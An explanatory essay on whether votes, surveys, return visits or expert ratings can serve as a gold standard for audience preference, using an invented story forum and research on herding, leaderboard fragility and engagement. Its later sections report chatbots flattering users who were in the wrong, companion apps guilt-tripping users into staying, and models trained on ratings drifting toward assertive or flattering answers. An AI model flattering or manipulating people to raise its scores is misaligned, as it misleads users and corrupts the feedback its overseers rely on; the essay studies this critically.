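# Can any measure of audience preference serve as the gold standard?

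## What would make a measure of audience preference a gold standard?

A measure of audience preference is a number meant to show how much people like what they read, watch or use. Examples include television ratings, star reviews, forum upvotes and thumbs-up clicks on a chatbot's answers. These measures often give conflicting results, so people look for a gold standard, a measure they treat as correct by definition and use to judge the others.

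Suppose a company runs a forum where members post short stories and upvote the ones they like. The company uses those votes to train a reward model, which predicts how many upvotes a story will get, and then trains a language model to write stories that score higher with the reward model. Every new version scores higher than the last. To find out whether the language model has learned what readers like or only how to score well with the reward model, the company compares the newest version with an older one in three other ways. Readers who answer a survey rate the new stories higher, readers return to the site about as often as before, and a panel of editors prefers the older version's stories.

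The company is invented, but researchers work on much the same task. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for creative writing, includes a prompt that asks a language model to predict which of two pieces would get more upvotes on Reddit. *StoryAlign* (2026) trained reward models on pairs of stories and found that general-purpose reward models were poor at picking the preferred story in each pair.

The makers will release the new version if they trust the survey, or go back to the old one if they trust the editors. The return visits support neither choice.

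### Four measures

A vote is a quick judgement on an item, and it counts towards a public or internal score. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) count an upvote as engagement, which they define as any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. They drew up their definitions after a day-long workshop whose participants included staff from seven large platforms.

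Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of the active choice to use the platform, and platforms usually report it as daily or monthly active users. It is measured for people rather than items, so a story can collect votes but has no retention figure of its own. When the forum's return visits stay flat, the new stories may have made no difference, or they may have helped while something else on the site got worse.

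In an item-level survey, people answer a question about one item ("is this item worth your time?"), while in a user-level survey they answer about the service as a whole. Survey respondents differ from the people who vote on items. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform typically shows an item-level survey to a small random sample, whereas a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the engagement.

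Expert ratings come from people with training or standing in a field, such as editors, critics or juries. Platforms use a similar measure, which the workshop paper calls a quality metric. It is a score for an item that does not depend on who is looking at it. Paid raters, who need not be experts, sometimes assign these scores by following written guidelines. Readers in the survey report whether they liked a story, while an editor on the forum's panel judges whether it is good.

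### Construct, validity and reliability

All four numbers measure liking only indirectly. Social scientists call what a measure is meant to capture a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to computer science. Its first example is a person's height, which can be observed almost directly. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus a small error. If the errors fall evenly on both sides, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, so averaging more profiles won't remove the error.

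For the forum, one can write the score of a story as

score = C + b + e

where C is how much readers like it, b is an error that recurs every time, and e is an error that varies at random. A measure is reliable when e is small, so that repeating the measurement gives the same result. It is valid when it captures C, which requires b to be small too. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, draw the line in the same place: systematic error is a problem of validity, random error one of reliability. With a hundred thousand votes the random part all but vanishes, and b is exactly as large as it was with ten. A very steady number can therefore be steadily wrong.

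Nobody can observe C directly, so the evidence for a measure's validity has to be indirect. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct comes with a web of expectations about what it should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) restates the idea for economists and adds that no single check establishes a measure, though each one rules out some candidates. On the forum, a good measure of liking should rise when readers look up the author's other stories, but not because a story was posted on a Sunday evening.

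A study of Twitter shows how much researchers have to assume to measure what users value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) set out to estimate which notifications users valued, not just which ones they clicked. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each action indicated it. The model required them to fix the meaning of one action in advance, so they assumed that nobody who presses "See less often" values the tweet. Starting from an even chance that the user valued the tweet, the model estimated a probability of 0.65 after a click and 0.93 after a reply.

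Another version of the model used the same data and the same button but left out users' tendency to open a notification before pressing "See less often". In that version, a click lowered the probability of value to 0.32. This one change in the assumptions turned a click from evidence for value into evidence against it, and Milli and colleagues kept the version whose results matched what they expected of the construct. Such a match is a recognised kind of evidence for validity, but it also means that the researchers' idea of value shaped the measure from the start, through the button and their expectations.

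### What a gold standard does in medicine

Doctors evaluate a new test by comparing it with an established one. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such comparisons, calls the established test a reference standard, meaning the best available method for finding out whether a patient has the condition. It reserves the term gold standard for a reference standard that makes no errors. In *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?*, Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues (2014) use the term more loosely, for the best test available under reasonable conditions, and expect better tests to replace the gold standards of the past.

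In either sense, the standard serves the same purpose. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that researchers assume the reference is 100 per cent accurate, so they attribute any disagreement to the new test.

Errors in a reference test can make a better test look worse than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The reference test misses 20 of them and makes no other mistake, while a new scan classifies every patient correctly. Judged against the reference, the scan has 20 false alarms, so its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) comes out at 900 in 920, or 97.8 per cent, when it is really 100. The scan could not have scored better than the reference, because every disagreement counts as the scan's error. Pavlou and colleagues give a real example. Ai and colleagues compared chest CT scans for COVID-19 with a single laboratory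 test, and the scans' specificity came out at 25 per cent. But the laboratory test can miss early infections, so some of the scans' apparent false alarms may have been correct.

The makers of the forum model have the same problem. Whether they declare upvotes or the editors' judgments the standard, the other counts as wrong wherever the two differ. Declaring a standard provides no evidence about which is right.

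### Three conditions

Treating a measure as the gold standard means attributing every disagreement to error in the other measure. This is fair only if the standard could not have caused the disagreement itself. A gold standard for audience preference would therefore have to measure what the makers care about, give consistent readings from day to day, and be beyond the influence of the system it is used to judge.

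Reliability is easy to achieve with enough votes or survey answers, but harder with ratings by a handful of people. Human judgement has long served as the gold standard in research on computer-generated text, yet Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of such studies that found inconsistent definitions of the qualities being judged and vague instructions to the judges. Researchers validate automatic judges by how well they correlate with those human ratings. If the ratings do not capture the intended quality, a high correlation does not show that the automatic judge captures it.

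The condition about influence needs some care, because a standard has to respond to the system in one way. A survey that better stories could not move would be useless. What the condition forbids is any movement that does not come from C. Comparing the new version of the forum model with the old one gives

difference in score = difference in C + difference in b + noise

If politeness makes readers add half a star to every story, the bias is the same for both versions of the model and cancels out, so the survey still ranks them correctly. But if the company trains the model on the survey answers, training favours whatever raises the score, whether readers like the stories more or are flattered into rating them generously. The bias then differs between the versions, and the comparison is no longer reliable. A measure with a known, constant bias can therefore be better for comparing versions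 than a more accurate measure that the model has been trained on.

Medical researchers know milder forms of the problem. One is incorporation bias, which arises when the new test forms part of the reference. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study in which Mater and colleagues tested how well X-rays and CT scans detect faulty shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at those same images. The checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues also includes whether the people who read the reference test already knew the result of the new one. The forum's editors would fail this check if they could see each story's vote count while they read.

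The usual protection is a held-out measure, one that played no part in training or selecting the system. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), from the company Chance AI, applied this rule to a test of whether AI models can tell good design and writing from bad. Only expert ratings count as correct answers, and engagement data may help to train a model but may never enter the test. But holding a measure out does not fix faults it already had. In their pilot of 250 pairs, the experts' preferred item came first 95.6 per cent of the time, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6 per cent. The team found this themselves and released a tool that shuffles the positions.

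Platforms have often already used their held-out measures to shape their systems, so those measures are no longer independent checks. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using item-level surveys to build models that predict survey answers, and YouTube has published how it uses such predictions in ranking. The same can happen with retention even if no model is trained on it. Teams commonly run A/B tests and judge the results partly by daily active users. A company that has spent years keeping the changes that brought people back cannot treat return visits as an independent check on its system.

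### Which preference, and whose?

A measure could be perfectly stable, and the system could have no influence over it, yet it could still capture the wrong construct, because "what the audience prefers" can mean at least four things. Suppose a reader opens the forum at eleven at night and chooses to read six instalments of a serial, each of which ends on a cliffhanger. In a survey, she says she wants more self-contained stories. If she thought about it unhurriedly, knowing how such evenings tend to go, she might endorse reading two instalments and then going to bed. What benefits her may be different again, since perhaps only the serial takes her mind off work, and it does her more good than she believes.

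Votes, clicks and, over a longer period, retention record what people choose, while surveys record what they say they want. The two can conflict. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. No routine measure records what people would endorse on reflection. Companies have tried to measure benefit, with little success. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a large change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the change and those who had gone six months without it. They warn against treating such null results as proof that platforms have no effect.

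The three verdicts on the forum model may therefore all be correct. Readers may enjoy the new stories more, keep the habits they had, and be reading worse prose. Jacobs and Wallach argue that some disputes about fairness seem to be about which measure is accurate but are really about what "fairness" should mean, which is a question of values. The same applies to audience preference. More data can show that a survey is a poor guide to what readers enjoy, but it can't show that the forum should aim for enjoyment.

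There is also the matter of whose preference counts. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model an audience with two kinds of taste. Put in forum terms, one reader in five loves experimental fiction and gets a value of +4 from each such story, while the other four find it tiresome and get −1. The average is

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0

which is the value of reading nothing. An average of zero suggests an audience that does not care, and here everyone cares. If each reader casts one vote, the same preferences produce four downvotes for every upvote, which suggests a bad story. Suppose next that everyone gets +1 from an ordinary adventure. Ranked by average, the adventure wins every time and the audience gets 1 per reader. If each group got its own favourite, the figure would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6.

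Besbes and colleagues use a mathematical model of a platform that suggests two items at a time and looks far ahead. In the model, a policy that starts by mixing in niche items raised users' utility by 53.4 per cent and lowered engagement by 0.12 per cent, compared with a policy of only ever showing popular items. The figures involve no real users and depend on a small group that gains a great deal. Still, a platform that measured only engagement would drop the better policy because of that tiny loss.

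### True standards and agreed ones

Some audience measures work as standards without meeting the three conditions, because their users have agreed to treat them as standards. In the United States, networks and advertisers have long used viewing figures from the research company Nielsen to buy and sell commercial time, and the trade calls those figures its currency. In 2021 the industry's auditor, the Media Rating Council, suspended its accreditation of Nielsen's national ratings because the company had undercounted viewing during the pandemic. It restored the accreditation in 2023. Networks and advertisers still did most of their business on Nielsen's figures in the meantime, since a buyer and a seller can settle a price on a faulty figure as long as both accept it.

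An agreed standard can also be wrong. Until May 1991, the American trade magazine *Billboard* compiled its album chart from record shop staff's reports of which titles were selling best, and artists, labels and shops all relied on it. It then switched to counts from SoundScan, a company that collected barcode scans at the till. Country, rap and hard rock albums rose sharply. The public's taste can hardly have changed in a week, so the old chart had ranked these albums too low.

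*Billboard* could correct its chart because the chart had always been about sales, which tills can count. But even the corrected chart doesn't measure whether buyers liked what they bought. The forum's upvote total is also an agreed standard. It is convenient because members and staff all see it and rank stories by it, but their agreement is no evidence that it follows what readers like.

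## Do votes show what an audience likes?

Votes are easy to collect, and in far larger numbers than survey responses. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) covered about 140 million votes on 42 million comments in four online news communities. Votes come directly from the audience, without an editor in between, and each vote, unlike a return visit, applies to one item.

AI developers rely on votes too. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two language models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) write that such sites have become a gold standard for judging leading models by human preference. They find this reasonable because the method is easy to scale, needs no experts and draws on many different users.

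Large numbers should also cancel out the whims of individual voters, but only if the voters err independently. Suppose one vote on a story has an error with variance s², and the errors in any two votes have a correlation of ρ. The average of n votes then has an error variance of

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even a slight tendency to copy other voters can make a large number of votes much less informative. If the correlation between votes, ρ, is only 0.01, then 100,000 votes provide about as much evidence as 100 independent votes, and another 100,000 would add almost nothing. If ρ were zero, each vote would count as a separate piece of evidence.

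### Votes that follow other votes

Readers on the forum see a story's score before they vote on it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested the effect of such information in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website, Music Lab, that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them from one to five stars and could then download them.

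One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting from zero. If the counts had no influence, each song's popularity should have differed between worlds only by chance.

To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues took each song's share of all downloads in each world and averaged the differences between pairs of worlds. A song with 2 per cent of downloads in one world and 8 per cent in another has a difference of six percentage points. The researchers then randomly split the group that saw no counts in half 1,000 times and compared the halves in the same way. The worlds differed from each other more than the halves did. In all eight worlds, the popular songs were also further ahead of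 the unpopular ones than in the group without counts.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each participant saw the songs in a random order, and the counts still had an effect. In the second, the participants who saw counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and inequality and unpredictability both increased.

The counts still reflected taste to some extent. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among listeners who could not see the counts. The best songs by that measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A download total could therefore help separate a very good song from a very bad one, but it was a poor guide to which of two middling songs people would have chosen on their own.

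A later experiment used real votes rather than downloads, on a site much like the invented forum. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site where users voted on each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote or no vote. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that they had to randomize, since a comment with a high score may keep collecting upvotes simply because it is good.

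According to MIT News, a comment with an artificial upvote was 32 per cent more likely than an untreated one to get an upvote from the next person who saw it, and by the end its rating was 25 per cent higher on average. Artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but other readers responded with upvotes, and over time the two reactions cancelled out. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested that this site's users might simply have been inclined to vote positively.

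Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed positive herding, but those on economics, IT and general news did not.

An artificial upvote might have changed readers' opinions of a comment, or it might have drawn more votes from people who tend to upvote. Taylor reports little evidence that it changed the mix of voters. The share of upvotes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from people judging the same comment differently.

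A site can respond by hiding scores, as Reddit can do for a set time after someone posts a comment. This makes the early votes more independent, but copying can start once the score appears. Hiding scores also does little good if the page still puts the most popular items first, because readers can infer the scores from the order. Random order alone isn't enough either. In the first Music Lab experiment, which used random order, people still copied each other when they could see the counts. A site therefore needs to hide the scores and randomize the order, but then the votes no longer help readers find good stories, which is the main thing readers want from them.

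Herding distorts a comparison of two models less than it distorts a ranking of individual stories. If each version of the forum's model publishes a thousand stories, both will get some lucky early votes, and much of the luck will average out. But if one version writes openings that win quick upvotes, herding will enlarge that advantage, which may have little to do with the rest of the story.

### Who votes, and on what

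Most readers never leave a trace in the score. UPI (2013) reported that users viewed the comments in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times. That is about three ratings per hundred views at most. (One person can account for many views, so it isn't the share of users who vote.)

Low turnout would be harmless if the voters were a random sample of the readers. Suppose 9,000 readers prefer story A and 1,000 prefer story B. If 1 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second vote, A gets 90 votes and B gets 200. The totals don't show whether B's supporters voted more because they cared more, had more free time, or were the author's friends. So even if people who care more should count for more, the totals may not reflect how much they care.

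Taylor's finding about turnout concerns whether an artificial vote changed who voted, not whether voters in general resemble the readers who stay silent. More votes of the same kind can't show that either. To find out, the forum would have to ask some of the silent readers.

Vote counts also depend on how many people see an item. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes a loop on sites such as Reddit, where highly rated items rank higher, so more people see them, which raises their chance of further votes. This can happen even if voters don't copy each other. Suppose 5 per cent of the people who see each of two stories upvote it. If two early votes carry one story to the front page, where 10,000 people see it, while only 500 see the other, the stories end up with 500 and 25 upvotes.

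This is one of the easier errors to fix. The forum can divide upvotes by views, which gives 5 per cent for both stories, or it can reserve some places on the front page for randomly chosen stories. Random placement is better because people who read as far as page nine may be more generous, or fussier, than those who read only the front page. But with either fix, we still can't tell what the 95 views without a vote mean. The reader may have been bored or mildly pleased, or may never vote on anything.

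### How many votes a ranking depends on

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking competitors from their results against each other. Each language model i gets a score θᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Huang and colleagues asked how few votes one would have to remove to change the leader. They could not try every subset, so they used an approximation to find the most influential votes, deleted those and recalculated the ranking from scratch.

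In an older set of 57,477 votes, where two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first and second, deleting two votes made them swap places. In each of those votes, one of the leaders had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

Upsets carry this much weight because, when the model is fitted, each result pulls on a competitor's score in proportion to the gap between the result and the model's prediction. If the model predicts that a leader will beat a weak opponent 95 per cent of the time, a win pulls the leader's score up by 0.05 units and a defeat pulls it down by 0.95, so one eccentric or careless vote offsets nineteen ordinary ones.

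Huang and colleagues applied the same check to other leaderboards, and also to basketball. These are some of the smallest removals they found that changed the leader:

| Contest | Who or what decided the winner | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | The score of the game | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
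| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | A language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

When a few results decide first place, the top two may simply be very close, so a fragile lead doesn't prove that the votes are bad. In basketball, 17 results out of almost 110,000 decided which team came first, even though nobody doubts who won each game. The test is also designed to find the votes whose removal would most hurt the leader. Losing two votes at random would almost never change who comes first. The Chatbot Arena result is a reason to distrust the order of the top two, but hardly a reason to doubt that both were better than the model in 43rd place.

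MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, had the most robust rankings. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it used expert judges and better questions. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, since the ranking held up fairly well when a language model did the judging. MT-bench also included only six models, which may just have been further apart in quality.

The usual remedy is to publish margins of error and let close competitors share a rank. Chatbot Arena calculates these margins by resampling its votes. But Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where a model held first place alone, even with shared ranks allowed, and lost that position after a small number of votes were removed. They recommend asking voters how confident they are and filtering out requests that barely help distinguish good models from bad ones.

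Wider margins do not protect a leaderboard from people who vote in bad faith. Min and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. A precise ranking also does not help if honest voters all lean towards the wrong answers.

### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo investigated what people reward when they give an AI answer a single overall score. One group of paid online workers scored 900 texts from one to five by their own standards. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as irrelevance, repetition, false statements and refusal to answer. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

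Six of the ten faults affected the overall scores, and the other four hardly ever occurred, so the scores reflected much of what was wrong with the texts. Refusals lowered the scores most. False statements and answers that distorted information in the request lowered them far less. A reader spots a refusal at once but has to do some work to find a false statement.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar, or with authority. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The online workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Across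 all the answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores.

The models in this experiment are long out of date, and its raters were paid, whereas voters are volunteers. But volunteers have even less reason to check an answer than paid raters do. The forum's stories contain few facts to check, but noticing that chapter nine contradicts chapter two takes a similar effort.

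Training on such judgements may also make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a Meta model trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. This evidence comes from a single model, and the researchers call it preliminary.

A leaderboard can try to remove the influence of style statistically, by adding a term for it to the Bradley–Terry model. For length, the formula becomes

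P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + γ(Lᵢ − Lⱼ))

where L is the length of an answer and γ is the advantage that voters give to each extra word. Suppose one model beats its rival 60 per cent of the time and always writes 200 words more. If the votes as a whole suggest that 200 extra words would turn an even contest into a 58 per cent win, the adjusted figure for the longer-winded model is about 52 per cent.

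The correction works only for features that somebody has thought of and can measure, and a confident tone is harder to measure than length. The formula also doesn't separate voters' liking for length itself from their liking for the useful detail in a longer answer, so it may remove merit along with bias. The correlation reported by Hosking and colleagues is ambiguous in a similar way, since assertiveness may make an answer seem better, or quality may make it seem more assertive.

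### Flattering answers

Flattery is harder to correct for because it can affect an answer's content as well as its style. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people ask a chatbot about a quarrel. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models' answers supported the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

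Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In two, participants imagined themselves as the writer of one of these posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live conversations, those with the approving chatbot were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. But afterwards they were also 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or put things right. These effects were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, they apologised or admitted fault 50 per cent of the time after an approving reply and 75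 per cent after a disapproving one.

Whether the high ratings were a mistake depends on what they were meant to measure. They may have been accurate as a measure of how much people liked the reply. But people who ask for advice often want an outside opinion, and many of these participants believed they had received one. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they called the approving AI objective as often as the disapproving one. Their ratings therefore rested partly on a false belief about what they were rating. The other person in the quarrel, who may have missed out on an apology, did not rate the replies.

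The experiments have limits. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral version, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of being scolded. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves.

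The Reddit test is also somewhat circular, because its standard for who was in the wrong is the top comment under each post, and comments reach the top through votes. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned human baselines of this kind in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026). In their response, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Their result had also held when they checked it against the judgements of paid online workers.

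The remedies for herding and style do little here. Participants saw no scores from other people, so they had none to copy. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and flattery had much the same effect on people's judgement of the quarrel. In another, they told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People rated the reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but its flattery swayed them just as much, so a label can change the ratings without changing the effect that makes them misleading.

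A gold standard must be beyond the system's influence, and votes also fail this condition if training on them teaches a model to flatter. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Measuring return visits may not reveal flattery, since participants also said they were more likely to go back to the chatbot that had told them they were right.

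## Does coming back show that people value what they got?

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments only said they would use the flattering chatbot again. Actually returning is stronger evidence that people value what they got. A reader who opens the forum on Tuesday and again on Thursday has decided twice to spend time there that she could spend on something else. A catchy title can get her to click once, but such titles can't easily keep her coming back for weeks, because she learns what kind of story usually follows them.

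Return visits also avoid some of the problems with votes. Every reader either comes back or stays away, so the measure includes the many readers who never vote. It is also less prone to herding, since readers don't see how many others came back.

But because retention can't be measured for a single story, platforms have to estimate how much each kind of click or comment adds to it, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the industry has no agreed way to do this. Experiments to estimate it have to be large and long. Records of past behaviour are easier to use, but people who write long comments may differ from other users in ways the records don't capture, and those differences, rather than the commenting, may be what keeps them coming back.

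### How long to wait

A change that harms a service can raise its use at first. Facebook removed some of the quality terms, which push down things like clickbait, from the formula that ranked feeds for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years it was less active than users whose feeds had kept all the quality terms.

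YouTube saw the same pattern when it made the opposite change. It lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a group without the change.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments platforms use to decide whether to launch a feature typically last one or two weeks. After a test that short, YouTube would probably have gone back to recommending tabloid videos, and Facebook would have concluded that its clickbait filters were reducing activity.

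Both results are second-hand. The two-year figure comes from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and the YouTube figures come from an executive's remarks in a book by the investor John Doerr. They also concern activity and watch time, which are related to retention but not the same as it. Still, two companies found that an effect reversed when they measured it after a longer wait, and in both cases the later results favoured the videos and posts that most people would call better.

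The long run doesn't always favour restraint, though. Several platforms have kept some users for months or years on a feed sorted mostly by date, with no ranking by predicted clicks and likes. Those users spent much less time on the service and came back less. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a feed of this kind cut time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and by 10 per cent on Instagram, averaged over three months. So a company that trusts retention will also end up trusting engagement ranking, at least against this alternative. (The ordinary feeds in these comparisons included quality filters as well, so the credit doesn't all belong to the clicks.)

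### When use rises and value falls

People also come back to things they would rather leave alone. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

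Their model gives each user two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the item the user has just finished, and a deliberate self looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones, and describe a visit with four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self.
- W is the value of whatever the user could do elsewhere in the same time.
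- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. They call this moreishness.

A visit then has two phases. While the deliberate self still wants more, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to grip her. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases gives

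net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The deliberate self decides whether to visit at all, and does so only if the expected net value isn't negative.

For the reader of the forum's serials, let v = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8. Suppose the company's model learns to end each instalment on a stronger cliffhanger, which raises p and changes nothing else.

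| Moreishness (p) | Instalments per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | She stops visiting | – |

The forum records its reader's visits growing from five instalments to eight, while their value to her falls from 3 to zero. Then she quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that makes visits longest leaves the user with no net benefit.

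Return visits indicate value better than session length does, because in the model the deliberate self decides whether to come back. But they don't show how much a visit is worth. The reader in the table keeps visiting until the value drops below zero, so a visit worth 3 and a visit worth 0.1 look the same. The forum's return figure was flat when the company compared its two versions, but readers could still have lost most of the value they used to get.

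A cliffhanger may make the serial better as well as more moreish. If v increases from 1.6 to 2 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, the visit's value rises from 3 to 4, even though the reader still stays one instalment too long. The company can't tell this case from the one in the table by session length, which grows by the same amount in both.

The forum can interrupt readers by suggesting a break after the fifth instalment. If many leave at once, they were probably reading on impulse, since readers who still wanted more would mostly carry on.

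Some products try to keep users from leaving just as they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied chatbots that act as a friend or partner. In more than a third of 1,200 real farewells on popular companion apps, the chatbot tried to keep the user there, for example with a guilt trip or a hint about something the user would miss. In experiments with American adults, the strongest of these replies led to up to 14 times as much further chatting as an ordinary goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra chatting.

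The same replies that kept people in the session longer also made them more inclined to give up the app, which counts in favour of retention as the better of the two measures. But participants were only stating their intentions after a short exchange, and someone who has been attached to a companion for a year may react differently.

### People who have left

In the table above, one reader quits. In a real audience, people quit at different points because they have different things to do instead, and their leaving can make the figures for the remaining users look better.

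Suppose the forum has 200 readers. W is still 1 for half of them, but 0.5 for the other half, who have less enjoyable ways to spend their evenings. Without cliffhangers, everyone visits and reads five instalments, or 1,000 in total. When p reaches 0.8, a visit is worth −1 to the first group, so they leave. It is still worth 3.5 to the second group, who now read nine instalments each. The average visit has grown by 80 per cent, but the number of readers has halved and total reading has dropped to 900 instalments.

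A company that averages over its current visitors would see this as a success. Surveys on the site also miss people who have left. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking the number of users and the total volume of use as well, because longer sessions with fewer users point to content that resembles junk food.

Even the number of users can be misleading if new users replace the people who leave. It is safer to fix a list of people at the start and keep counting all of them, recording a zero for anyone who has left. This is easy to do in a randomized experiment if the analysts keep everyone in the group they started in.

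The example also shows that return visits measure how the forum compares with each reader's alternatives. The readers who stay are those with the least else to do. If a rival site closed, retention would rise even though the stories were no better.

### Habit

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, last week's visits have no effect on the wish to visit this week. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested whether that holds for social media. They treat addiction as habit formation, where use today raises demand tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

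To measure habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

Both groups had the same apps throughout, so the later difference in use came from the participants' recent past. A company that compared the groups' use in those weeks without knowing about the payments might have thought that one group had a worse product.

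But habit alone need not harm anyone. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that it can come from learning or from an investment that pays off. A reader who has followed a serial for a year gets more from the next instalment than a newcomer would.

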